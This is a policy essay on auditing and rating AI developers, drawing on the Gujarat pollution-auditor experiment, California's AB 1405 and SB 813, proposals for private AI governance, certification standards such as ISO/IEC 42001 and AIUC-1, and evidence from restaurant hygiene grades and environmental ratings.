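Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

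The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one. For the plants in the new system, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, so a plant couldn't withhold payment after a bad report.
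- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the repeat measurements earned more.

The repeat measurements also covered plants under the old system, and they showed that ordinary auditing was largely dishonest. Auditors reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a dangerous form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

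Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than from some firms being more honest or competent than others.

Emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. This drop was modest on average and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at most risk, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

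The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Nobody can rerun last spring's outside testing of an AI model the way an inspector can remeasure a chimney a week later, but a second auditor could still read the same contract and access logs and check whether the first had missed the four days. Gujarat also had plenty of audit firms, whereas only a handful of organizations can currently evaluate an advanced AI model, and assigning auditors from a pool of two or three would leave little room for randomness.

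Central payment would be easier to copy. If every large developer paid 0.02 percent of its annual revenue into a fund, one with revenue of $500 million would pay $100,000 a year and one with $50 billion would pay $10 million. But if the payments were voluntary, the biggest contributor could threaten to leave after a bad grade, and careless developers would never join. The fund would need either a law requiring developers to pay or donors who could replace the money lost if a developer left.

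Some developers seem open to government or pooled funding for evaluators. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 include such funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### California's registered auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without joining a state registry.

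To register, an auditor submits its procedures, any accreditations and a list of the California laws it audits under. The independence rules are stricter than any that now apply to AI evaluators. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't audit a system it helped design or run. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the matter under audit.

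Reasonable payment from the audited company doesn't in itself count as a conflict of interest. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but may start negotiating the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have banned auditors from taking such jobs for a year. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of those in the act.

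The auditor must describe what it couldn't assess and any material gaps in its access. If Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier, refuses to show its contract with outside testers, and that contract falls within the audit's scope, the auditor must include the limitation in its report. But the auditor gives the report to Alder, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the public may not see the findings even though it learns who the auditors are.

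SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors the state designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has competent staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). Each IVO must report its methods and relevant changes in its funding every year, and the state can suspend or remove it for poor work.

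That payment rule prevents the crudest conflict of interest, in which a developer pays only for a pass, but the developer can still hire a friendlier IVO the next year. The Gujarat plants didn't need to make payment conditional on a pass, because their auditors knew the plants would choose whom to hire next time.

Neither law requires anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but SB 813 offers a small legal incentive. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a developer's favor. An audit could also count against the developer, for example if the auditor warned about weak monitoring six months before an attack and the developer did nothing. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least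 ten years.

Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom moved up two deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The IVO criteria are now due by May 1, 2027, instead of January 2028, and the registry by December 1, 2027, instead of January 2029. Newsom also asked for advice on tougher measures, such as placing IVOs inside large developers and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file.

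The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They call for the state to set baseline standards and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, CalMatters reports, the state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers no longer chose their own auditors.

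Having the state assign auditors would bring California closer to the Gujarat system. Developers would apparently still pay, since another recommendation would add a surcharge to their audit fees to fund public computing. To match Gujarat fully, California would also need to pay auditors a flat fee through a state fund and recheck a sample of audits. All of this needs new legislation, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be governor by the time any bill passes.

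### Could the same bodies certify more than compliance?

Under the version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee considered in July, a new state commission would have written two kinds of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether an AI system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded the law, followed emerging best practice and achieved demonstrable results. IVOs would have applied the advanced standard. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill partly because it would give developers that exceeded the minimum a credible way to prove it.

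TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that a Californian definition of exceeding the law would add to a patchwork of state schemes, because Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own. It argued that developers might face several technically incompatible sets of best practices. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had also opposed AB 1405, describing the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent".

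TechNet's objection is weaker against a single national rating than against fifty state certificates. The shortage of auditors is a problem for any scheme, but registering auditors and setting standards for them is a sensible way to start fixing it.

The enacted law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard. But it still defines IVOs by their ability to assess risk, which is broader than checking compliance, and it does not bar them from assessing practice above the legal minimum. Alder could therefore hire an IVO to confirm that every major model got three weeks of outside testing, even though no law requires such testing.

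The certificate would be hard to compare with anyone else's. Birch might hire a different IVO that asked for only one week, and both developers could advertise themselves as independently verified. AB 1405's independence rules might not apply, because they govern audits related to compliance. An IVO assessing voluntary practice would mainly have to meet the looser criteria in SB 813.

A public rater could solve the first problem by supplying the standard. It would publish its indicators, accept evidence from any IVO that checked them in full, and do the grading itself. The IVO would get the access that a charity lacks, and the rater would take no money from the developer. The rater should also contract a second auditor to repeat a sample of the checks. Otherwise, the developer's choice of IVO would still influence the grade.

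### Three proposals for private oversight

The law scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a voluntary rating modeled on film ratings. Hollywood's trade association set up its rating system in 1968, largely to head off government censorship. A board of parents watches each film and votes on a rating. The studio pays a fee and can appeal, cut a scene and resubmit, or release the film without a rating. But many cinemas refuse to show unrated films, so studios are under pressure to submit their films even though the law doesn't require it.

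A public rating would give AI buyers an easy-to-read label without the need for new legislation. If large corporate customers refused to buy unrated models, as many cinemas refuse to show unrated films, developers who wanted their business would have to take part.

Film studios pay to have their films rated, and the rating system seems to survive this issuer-pays arrangement because its mistakes are so visible. Viewers can check a rating by watching the film, so if the board calls a violent film suitable for children, parents find out on the first weekend. Buyers can't see an AI developer's testing, so a lenient AI rating could last much longer.

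A defender of the film model could reply that AI raters would examine records as well as the product, and that a modest voluntary rating next year is better than an ideal one that is never introduced. This is a good argument for starting with things outsiders can test themselves, such as resistance to hidden instructions. It is a weaker argument for rating the security of model weights or checks on internal systems, because a label might reassure buyers about something nobody has examined.

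In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that choose to take part. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it wrongfully harms) for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. Government could revoke the license of a private body that ignored violations.

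Ball doubts that courts should set AI safety standards, because they decide case by case, after the harm, and often years later. A developer that knows which precautions will protect it can take them now. SB 813 took this approach when it began in 2025, offering certified developers a legal defense, but it ended with the much weaker clause about relevant evidence.

If certified developers have legal immunity and a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital, the patients may have nobody to sue who can pay. Immunity also removes a reason for developers to take precautions the standard doesn't mention. Ball answers that the standards can change quickly and that licensing keeps the certifiers honest. But immunity could be worth billions to a large developer, and it would be worth most to the developer with the riskiest model, so certifiers would face more pressure to be lenient than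 the bond rating agencies did.

Immunity also suits a certificate better than a rating, because a developer that passes gets the full reward and has no further reason to exceed the standard. A legislature could preserve some incentive to improve by linking the amount of protection to the grade, for example by capping damages at a lower level for an A than for a C. But that would also make every grade worth challenging in court.

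Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would make private oversight compulsory. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their proposal, government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Every developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective ways to achieve them. Hadfield has since advised on California's November recommendations. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

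Developers would still choose their regulator, so critics can point to the banks that shopped for bond ratings. Hadfield and Clark reply that government would supervise the private regulators and revoke the license of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes. Competition would then reward effective methods rather than leniency.

This should work for accidents that happen often enough to count, but it works badly for disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator lets the yearly chance of a catastrophe at its clients rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. It would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, in which case its record would look the same as a strict regulator's. Government would have to judge it on near misses, the results of surprise tests and the quality of its audits. A public rating needs the same indicators, which have the same weaknesses there.

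All three proposals depend on someone overseeing the rating body. Frazier's model relies mainly on the body's reputation, whereas Ball's proposal and Hadfield and Clark's proposal let government close it down by revoking its license. Licensing is the stronger safeguard, provided officials are willing to use that power even when there are few qualified auditors.

### What a certificate attests today

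Developers can already pay an outside body to examine their AI management system and certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to manage its development or use of AI. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

An auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 might confirm that a developer has a process for assessing risk, that a named person runs it, and that somebody reviews the results. The standard doesn't set a maximum level of danger for a model or a number of weeks for outside testing. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and later that year SaferAI scored the company's safety framework at 34 percent. The certificate and the score can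 both be accurate, because the certificate doesn't measure how much Anthropic promises in the framework.

AIUC-1 is closer to what the law firm wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI, created the standard for AI agents that businesses use. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor reviews the controls of the company being assessed, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data or takes harmful actions. They repeat the tests at least every three months, which suits a product that changes often.

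An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent, and the company that sells the agent often didn't build the model inside it. A contract-review agent could pass every test while the model's developer ignored warnings from its safety staff or ran poorly monitored agents on its internal systems. The certificate also isn't meant to cover how the developer protects the model's weights from theft or how it plans for a more dangerous successor.

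A rater should give ISO/IEC 42001 certification a little credit under governance, and only for the parts of the company the certificate covers. The rater should give AIUC-1 test results more credit, under how well safeguards withstand attack, if the developer publishes the failures along with the pass. Neither should raise the grade for outside testing before release unless the auditor checked that the testers had their three weeks.

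## What rated developers stand to gain or lose

A developer that wants an auditor to confirm three weeks of outside testing has to pay for the testing and the audit, and it may have to delay its model's release. If it cares only about money, it will exceed the legal minimum when a better score is worth more than the testing, audit and any delay cost it.

Let B be what the better score is worth in a year, C the direct cost of earning it, w the total weeks of delay and r the profit the developer loses in each week. The extra care pays if

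B > C + w × r

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from earlier, releases four major models a year. A better grade would bring it 300 more corporate contracts at a profit of $100,000 each, save $8 million on recruiting and cut its insurance premium by $2 million, so B is $40 million. Outside testing and its audit cost $1 million per model, and each week of delay costs $5 million.

| When the outsiders test | Testing and audit | Delay | Total cost | Does it pay? |
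|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Alder finishes its own tests, adding three weeks per model | $4 million | $60 million | $64 million | No |
| Alongside Alder's own tests, adding half a week per model | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million | Yes |

The delay caused by outside testing matters far more to developers than the fees. A rater can make that delay much shorter by accepting tests that run alongside the developer's own, as long as the testers get a few days at the end to check what changed in the final version.

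The rating makes Alder safer only if Alder wouldn't otherwise have commissioned the tests. A developer that already tests thoroughly, because it fears lawsuits or its founders worry about disasters, collects the $40 million without changing anything. Even then, the money might keep it from dropping the tests when competition gets tougher.

### Why some firms do more than the law requires

Alder wins its extra contracts only if some customers will pay for safety, but not all of them have to. Seema Arora and Shubhashis Gangopadhyay showed this for pollution in *Toward a Theoretical Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* (1995). In their model, two firms first choose how clean to be and then compete on price. All customers prefer the cleaner product, but richer customers will pay more for it.

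Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two AI developers compete for 70 buyers. The least concerned buyer values each unit of safety at $1,000, the next at $2,000, and so on up to $70,000. The law requires one unit, and for simplicity, running a model costs nothing.

If both developers supply one unit, their models are identical, so buyers take the cheaper one and the price falls toward zero. If one developer supplies two units, the two can charge different prices to different customers:

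| | Safer developer | Other developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units of safety | 2 | 1 |
| Price | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Buyers | About 40 | About 20 |
| Revenue | $1.6 million | $200,000 |

The safer developer gains if the second unit costs it less than $1.6 million. The other developer gains too, because the two no longer compete for the same customers. The roughly ten buyers who care least about safety buy from neither developer.

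In Arora and Gangopadhyay's model, a cleaner firm can charge a higher price because customers can see how clean each firm is. A safer AI developer needs something like a rating to show customers that it is safer before it can do the same.

### Effort just below a cut-off

If buyers look only at letter grades, a developer gains nothing from an improvement that leaves its letter unchanged. The next table uses the Future of Life Institute's published scores to show how far each company in the July 2026 AI Safety Index was from its next letter. The costs are illustrative, based on $5 million for each 0.1 increase in score.

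| Developer | Score | Next letter | Gap | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 0.02 | $1 million |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 0.04 | $2 million |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 0.05 | $2.5 million |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | 0.12 | $6 million |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | 0.13 | $6.5 million |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.23 | $11.5 million |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | 0.29 | $14.5 million |
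| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | 0.37 | $18.5 million |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 0.38 | $19 million |

If a higher letter grade is worth $10 million to each company, only the first five of the nine will improve. Google DeepMind and Meta scored just above a cut-off, so they have good reason not to let their scores fall but little reason to raise them.

Cut-offs can also encourage developers to improve. If buyers rewarded every hundredth of a point equally, and a whole letter grade was still worth $10 million, an extra 0.1 points would be worth only about $3 million. That improvement would cost $5 million, so none of the nine would make it.

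The institute publishes the numerical scores next to the letter grades, which should weaken the effect, but news reports may give only the letters. Axios reported the C+ and the two Cs at the top of the summer table, and the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) was about some of the worst grades possible. Companies also can't aim precisely at a cut-off while the reviewers' weights are secret.

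### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. From January 1998, restaurants received a card for the window after every inspection, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s.

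Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose about 0.7 percent at restaurants with a B and fell about 1 percent at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.

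Some of that rise probably came from lenient inspectors. Once the cards appeared, scores clustered at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. People who grade AI developers could feel the same sympathy or pressure. The AI Safety Index is partly protected against this because each reviewer grades separate domains and no single reviewer decides the overall letter grade.

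Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the grade card. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as under compulsory display, though owners may have been preparing for display to become compulsory in their city too. But restaurants with a B or C in those cities didn't earn significantly less than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. An AI rater should therefore print "declined to take part" next to the name of any developer that refuses, so that buyers don't assume it just hasn't been rated yet.

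Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to check whether kitchens had become cleaner, and estimated that compulsory grade cards cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. This became the study's best-known finding, and officials around the world cited it when they introduced restaurant grades.

The evidence that restaurant grade cards reduced illness in Los Angeles doesn't hold up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so illness was already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline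 in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles case is therefore good evidence that customers and businesses respond to grades, but weak evidence that fewer people got sick. A rater of AI developers could likewise see scores rise without proof that anyone is safer.

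The cards also had advantages that an AI rating lacks. Diners saw the grade as they chose where to eat, and another restaurant was usually nearby. Inspectors could enter any kitchen, and made about 75,000 visits in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The county could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. The grade became less useful for choosing between restaurants, though, as the share with an A grew from 58 to 83 percent by 2003.

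### Ratings of polluters

KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency, rated companies' environmental records for investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used an expansion in KLD's coverage to compare several hundred firms' ratings with their later emissions of toxic chemicals, which American companies have to report to the government. According to Chicago Booth's summary, firms with poor ratings cut their emissions more than firms with favorable ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

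This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a very dirty factory has more to clean up, and its emissions might have fallen faster than other factories' even without a rating. The comparison with unrated firms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the firms that KLD rated poorly differed from the rest.

Competitors' ratings also seem to affect how firms behave. Sharkey and Bromley found that rated manufacturers cut their emissions further when more of their peers were also rated, and that peers' ratings could affect even unrated firms. This gives AI raters a reason to grade all the main competitors at once, even those that refuse to cooperate.

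Good ratings may lead companies to perform worse. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), firms that KLD rated favorably in the early 1990s performed worse afterwards. Ratings might therefore help most with low-rated companies and do little, or even some harm, with high-rated ones. Grading against an absolute standard should limit complacency, since a company with a C+ is unlikely to believe it has done enough.

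### Who might act on an AI rating

Six groups could give a developer reasons to care about its grade.

| Audience | What it could do with a rating | What would show that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Business buyers | Reject bids from developers below a set grade | Procurement terms that name a grade |
| Consumers | Switch to another chatbot | Subscriptions that shift after a new edition |
| Investors | Demand better terms from a careless developer | A poor grade among the risks in a share prospectus |
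| Insurers | Charge a careful developer less | Premiums tied to grades |
| Staff | Avoid or leave a careless employer | Higher pay at badly rated developers for the same job |
| Legislators and officials | Make good practice compulsory, or inspect low scorers first | A law or inspection plan that uses the grades |

Business buyers have the most direct influence. The law firm could require at least a C in Risk Assessment before it considers a bid. Governments are larger customers and have begun asking for some of the same evidence as raters do. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to get documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from sellers of language models, though mainly to check for political bias.

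A large buyer may also want less caution. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and have since reversed those bans. In Alder's calculation, a customer like this would make B smaller, and a big enough contract would make it negative.

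Consumers have more personal reasons to care. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later died by suicide to harm themselves. A worried parent would probably learn more from the Current Harms grade than from the overall grade. But few parents will look up a nonprofit's report, and chatbots have no equivalent of the restaurant window where customers see a hygiene grade. An app store could solve this by showing the grade beside the download button.

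Investors already use similar ratings. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?*, note that environmental ratings influence billions of dollars of socially responsible investment. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, more than a third of the votes supported a request for a report on how the company uses AI. Other shareholders have less influence at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. A developer that sells shares to the public in the United States has to describe its material risks, so if its prospectus discussed a safety grade, that would show that the developer's lawyers thought investors might care about the grade.

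Insurers should be the most interested in these ratings, because they pay when something goes wrong. So far, some have avoided the risk because it is uncertain. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Others examine a system themselves before they insure it, as the reinsurer Munich Re has done since 2018. A public rating could save them part of that work. Insurers could eventually use their claims records to check whether developers with better grades cause fewer losses, which no rater can show today.

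Skilled staff are scarce, so developers have to take their opinions seriously. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. That is consistent with Anthropic's better grades, but its fast growth and heavy hiring could also explain it. Leike knew OpenAI from the inside and didn't need a rating, but one would be more useful to an engineer who has offers from two companies and no friends at either.

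Government officials can harm a developer more than any customer can. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. A good grade would be very valuable if it made such orders less likely, but it could also backfire. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) argues that a firm that does more than the law requires may head off new legislation, but if that fails, regulators may demand more of it than of its dirtier rivals. A developer that expects such demands has a reason to keep its good practices quiet.

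### Have AI developers responded?

Firms that KLD rated poorly later improved more than other firms, but AI developers' scores in the AI Safety Index showed the opposite pattern between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
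| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The Future of Life Institute gave five companies a D or D- in December, and by July their scores had fallen by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.04 for the top three. These scores therefore provide no evidence that poor grades lead to improvement. They also don't prove that the index failed or made things worse, since two indicators and one reviewer were new in July and seven months is a short time to reorganize a company.

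Five of eight companies answered the institute's survey in December, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. Five of nine answered in July, but the number would have fallen if another company had not replaced xAI. A company may answer only to earn credit in the index, without changing its safety practices.

Companies have published more about safety since the index began. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or expanded their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the risks of models used inside the company, and Meta's gives more detail on how it identifies risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that these updates came as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The law would have required most of this work even if nobody had graded the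 companies.

Public criticism has sometimes had a clearer effect. The institute's summer 2025 edition noted that OpenAI was then the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after press reports exposed restrictive terms in its agreements with departing staff. This suggests that embarrassment can change what developers do, but in this case it came from the press, which had documents that no rater had.

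Companies have also weakened their safety commitments, most obviously their pledges to pause. Competition and military contracts evidently mattered more to them than any resulting drop in their index grades.

A rater could test its own influence with an experiment. The institute already writes recommendations for each company, so it could prepare 60, publish a random 30 and hold back the rest until the next edition. If companies followed 15 of the published recommendations and 5 of the others, publication would probably account for about ten of the improvements, because the law and the competition would be the same for both groups. The experiment would delay useful safety advice by six months, so the rater should publish anything urgent and randomize only the rest.

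### Harm to strangers

Even a perfect rating won't make buyers pay for safety that mostly protects people other than them. Suppose extra testing costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which only $5 million would fall on its customers. Those customers would pay at most $5 million more, so the developer would lose money on the testing.

If courts made the developer pay for 60 percent of the harm to strangers, testing would save it another $27 million. That would bring the total benefit to $32 million, well above the cost, and the developer's insurer would want to know the developer's grade. A rating can't replace liability in this case, but it can help those who are liable act before harm occurs. Staff and officials may also care about strangers even when they have no financial reason to.

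### A good rank as advertising

Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it came first in the AI Safety Index, and many customers would never learn that its grade was a C+. If a developer can attract customers by ranking first in a weak group, it has less reason to improve.

KLD's record suggests that a rater's praise is less reliable than its criticism. Chatterji and colleagues found that KLD's lists of environmental "concerns" summarized firms' past performance fairly well, but its lists of "strengths" did not accurately predict later pollution or violations. An AI rater might similarly learn more from a missing release protocol than from an impressive research program.

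The rater can reduce misleading advertising by trademarking its name and licensing it only for advertisements that show the letter grade next to the rank. It can't control what a sales team says in a meeting, but the law firm can check the grade in a minute.

### Could a rating delay better laws?

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled when this works and who gains. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to prevent voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a stricter law.

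As a made-up example, suppose a strict AI safety law would be worth $10 million to the public and campaigning for it would cost $4 million, leaving a gain of $6 million. If developers voluntarily take precautions worth $7 million to the public, the law would add only $3 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public ends up $1 million better off than if it had campaigned, and developers avoid the stricter law. If campaigning cost more than $10 million, developers could skip the precautions without risking the law.

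The data are consistent with the idea that the threat of regulation leads companies to cut emissions. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them at the time. States with more members of conservation groups had lower releases. Maxwell and colleagues also tentatively suggest that compulsory disclosure of emissions made regulation a more credible threat. A public AI rating might do the same, since campaigners who can cite failing grades have less research to do.

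However, the model assumes that companies can't take back their voluntary measures. AI developers can, as their retreat from pause pledges shows. If developers took $7 million of precautions while a bill was pending and dropped them once the bill failed, the public would have neither the precautions nor the law.

People may also settle for too little. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programs reduced support for strict regulation among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An accord that all the leading developers sign, like the White House accord of September 2026, is therefore more likely to weaken support for a law than one company's policy is.

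A generous rating would make legislators less likely to act, because they could point to a row of As and move on. They can't do that when the highest grade is a C+. The rater should also list the practices it thinks should become compulsory, so that nobody mistakes its grades for a substitute for legislation.

### Developers that ignore their grade

A developer can ignore a published F, but strong performers sometimes ignore ratings too. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, examines Maricopa County in Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether the county posted their hygiene grades online. Only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade, and the best A restaurants were less likely to post than weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants didn't post because they wanted to show that they didn't need the grade. The law firm therefore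 shouldn't assume that every developer that refuses to cooperate is hiding something, although it can't tell which ones are.

In the example with 70 buyers, the less safe developer can profitably ignore the rating. It earns $200,000 from customers who care more about price, and only because its competitor is visibly safer. A rating helps careful buyers avoid such a developer but doesn't drive it out of the market.

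A stricter legal minimum would force the less safe developer to improve, and in Arora and Gangopadhyay's model this can push the cleaner firm to do more as well. Suppose the law raises the minimum from 1 unit of safety to 1.5. The safer developer, still at 2 units, now has a closer competitor, and its revenue falls from $1.6 million to about $930,000. Moving up to 2.5 units would then raise its revenue by about $770,000, compared with about $670,000 under the old minimum.
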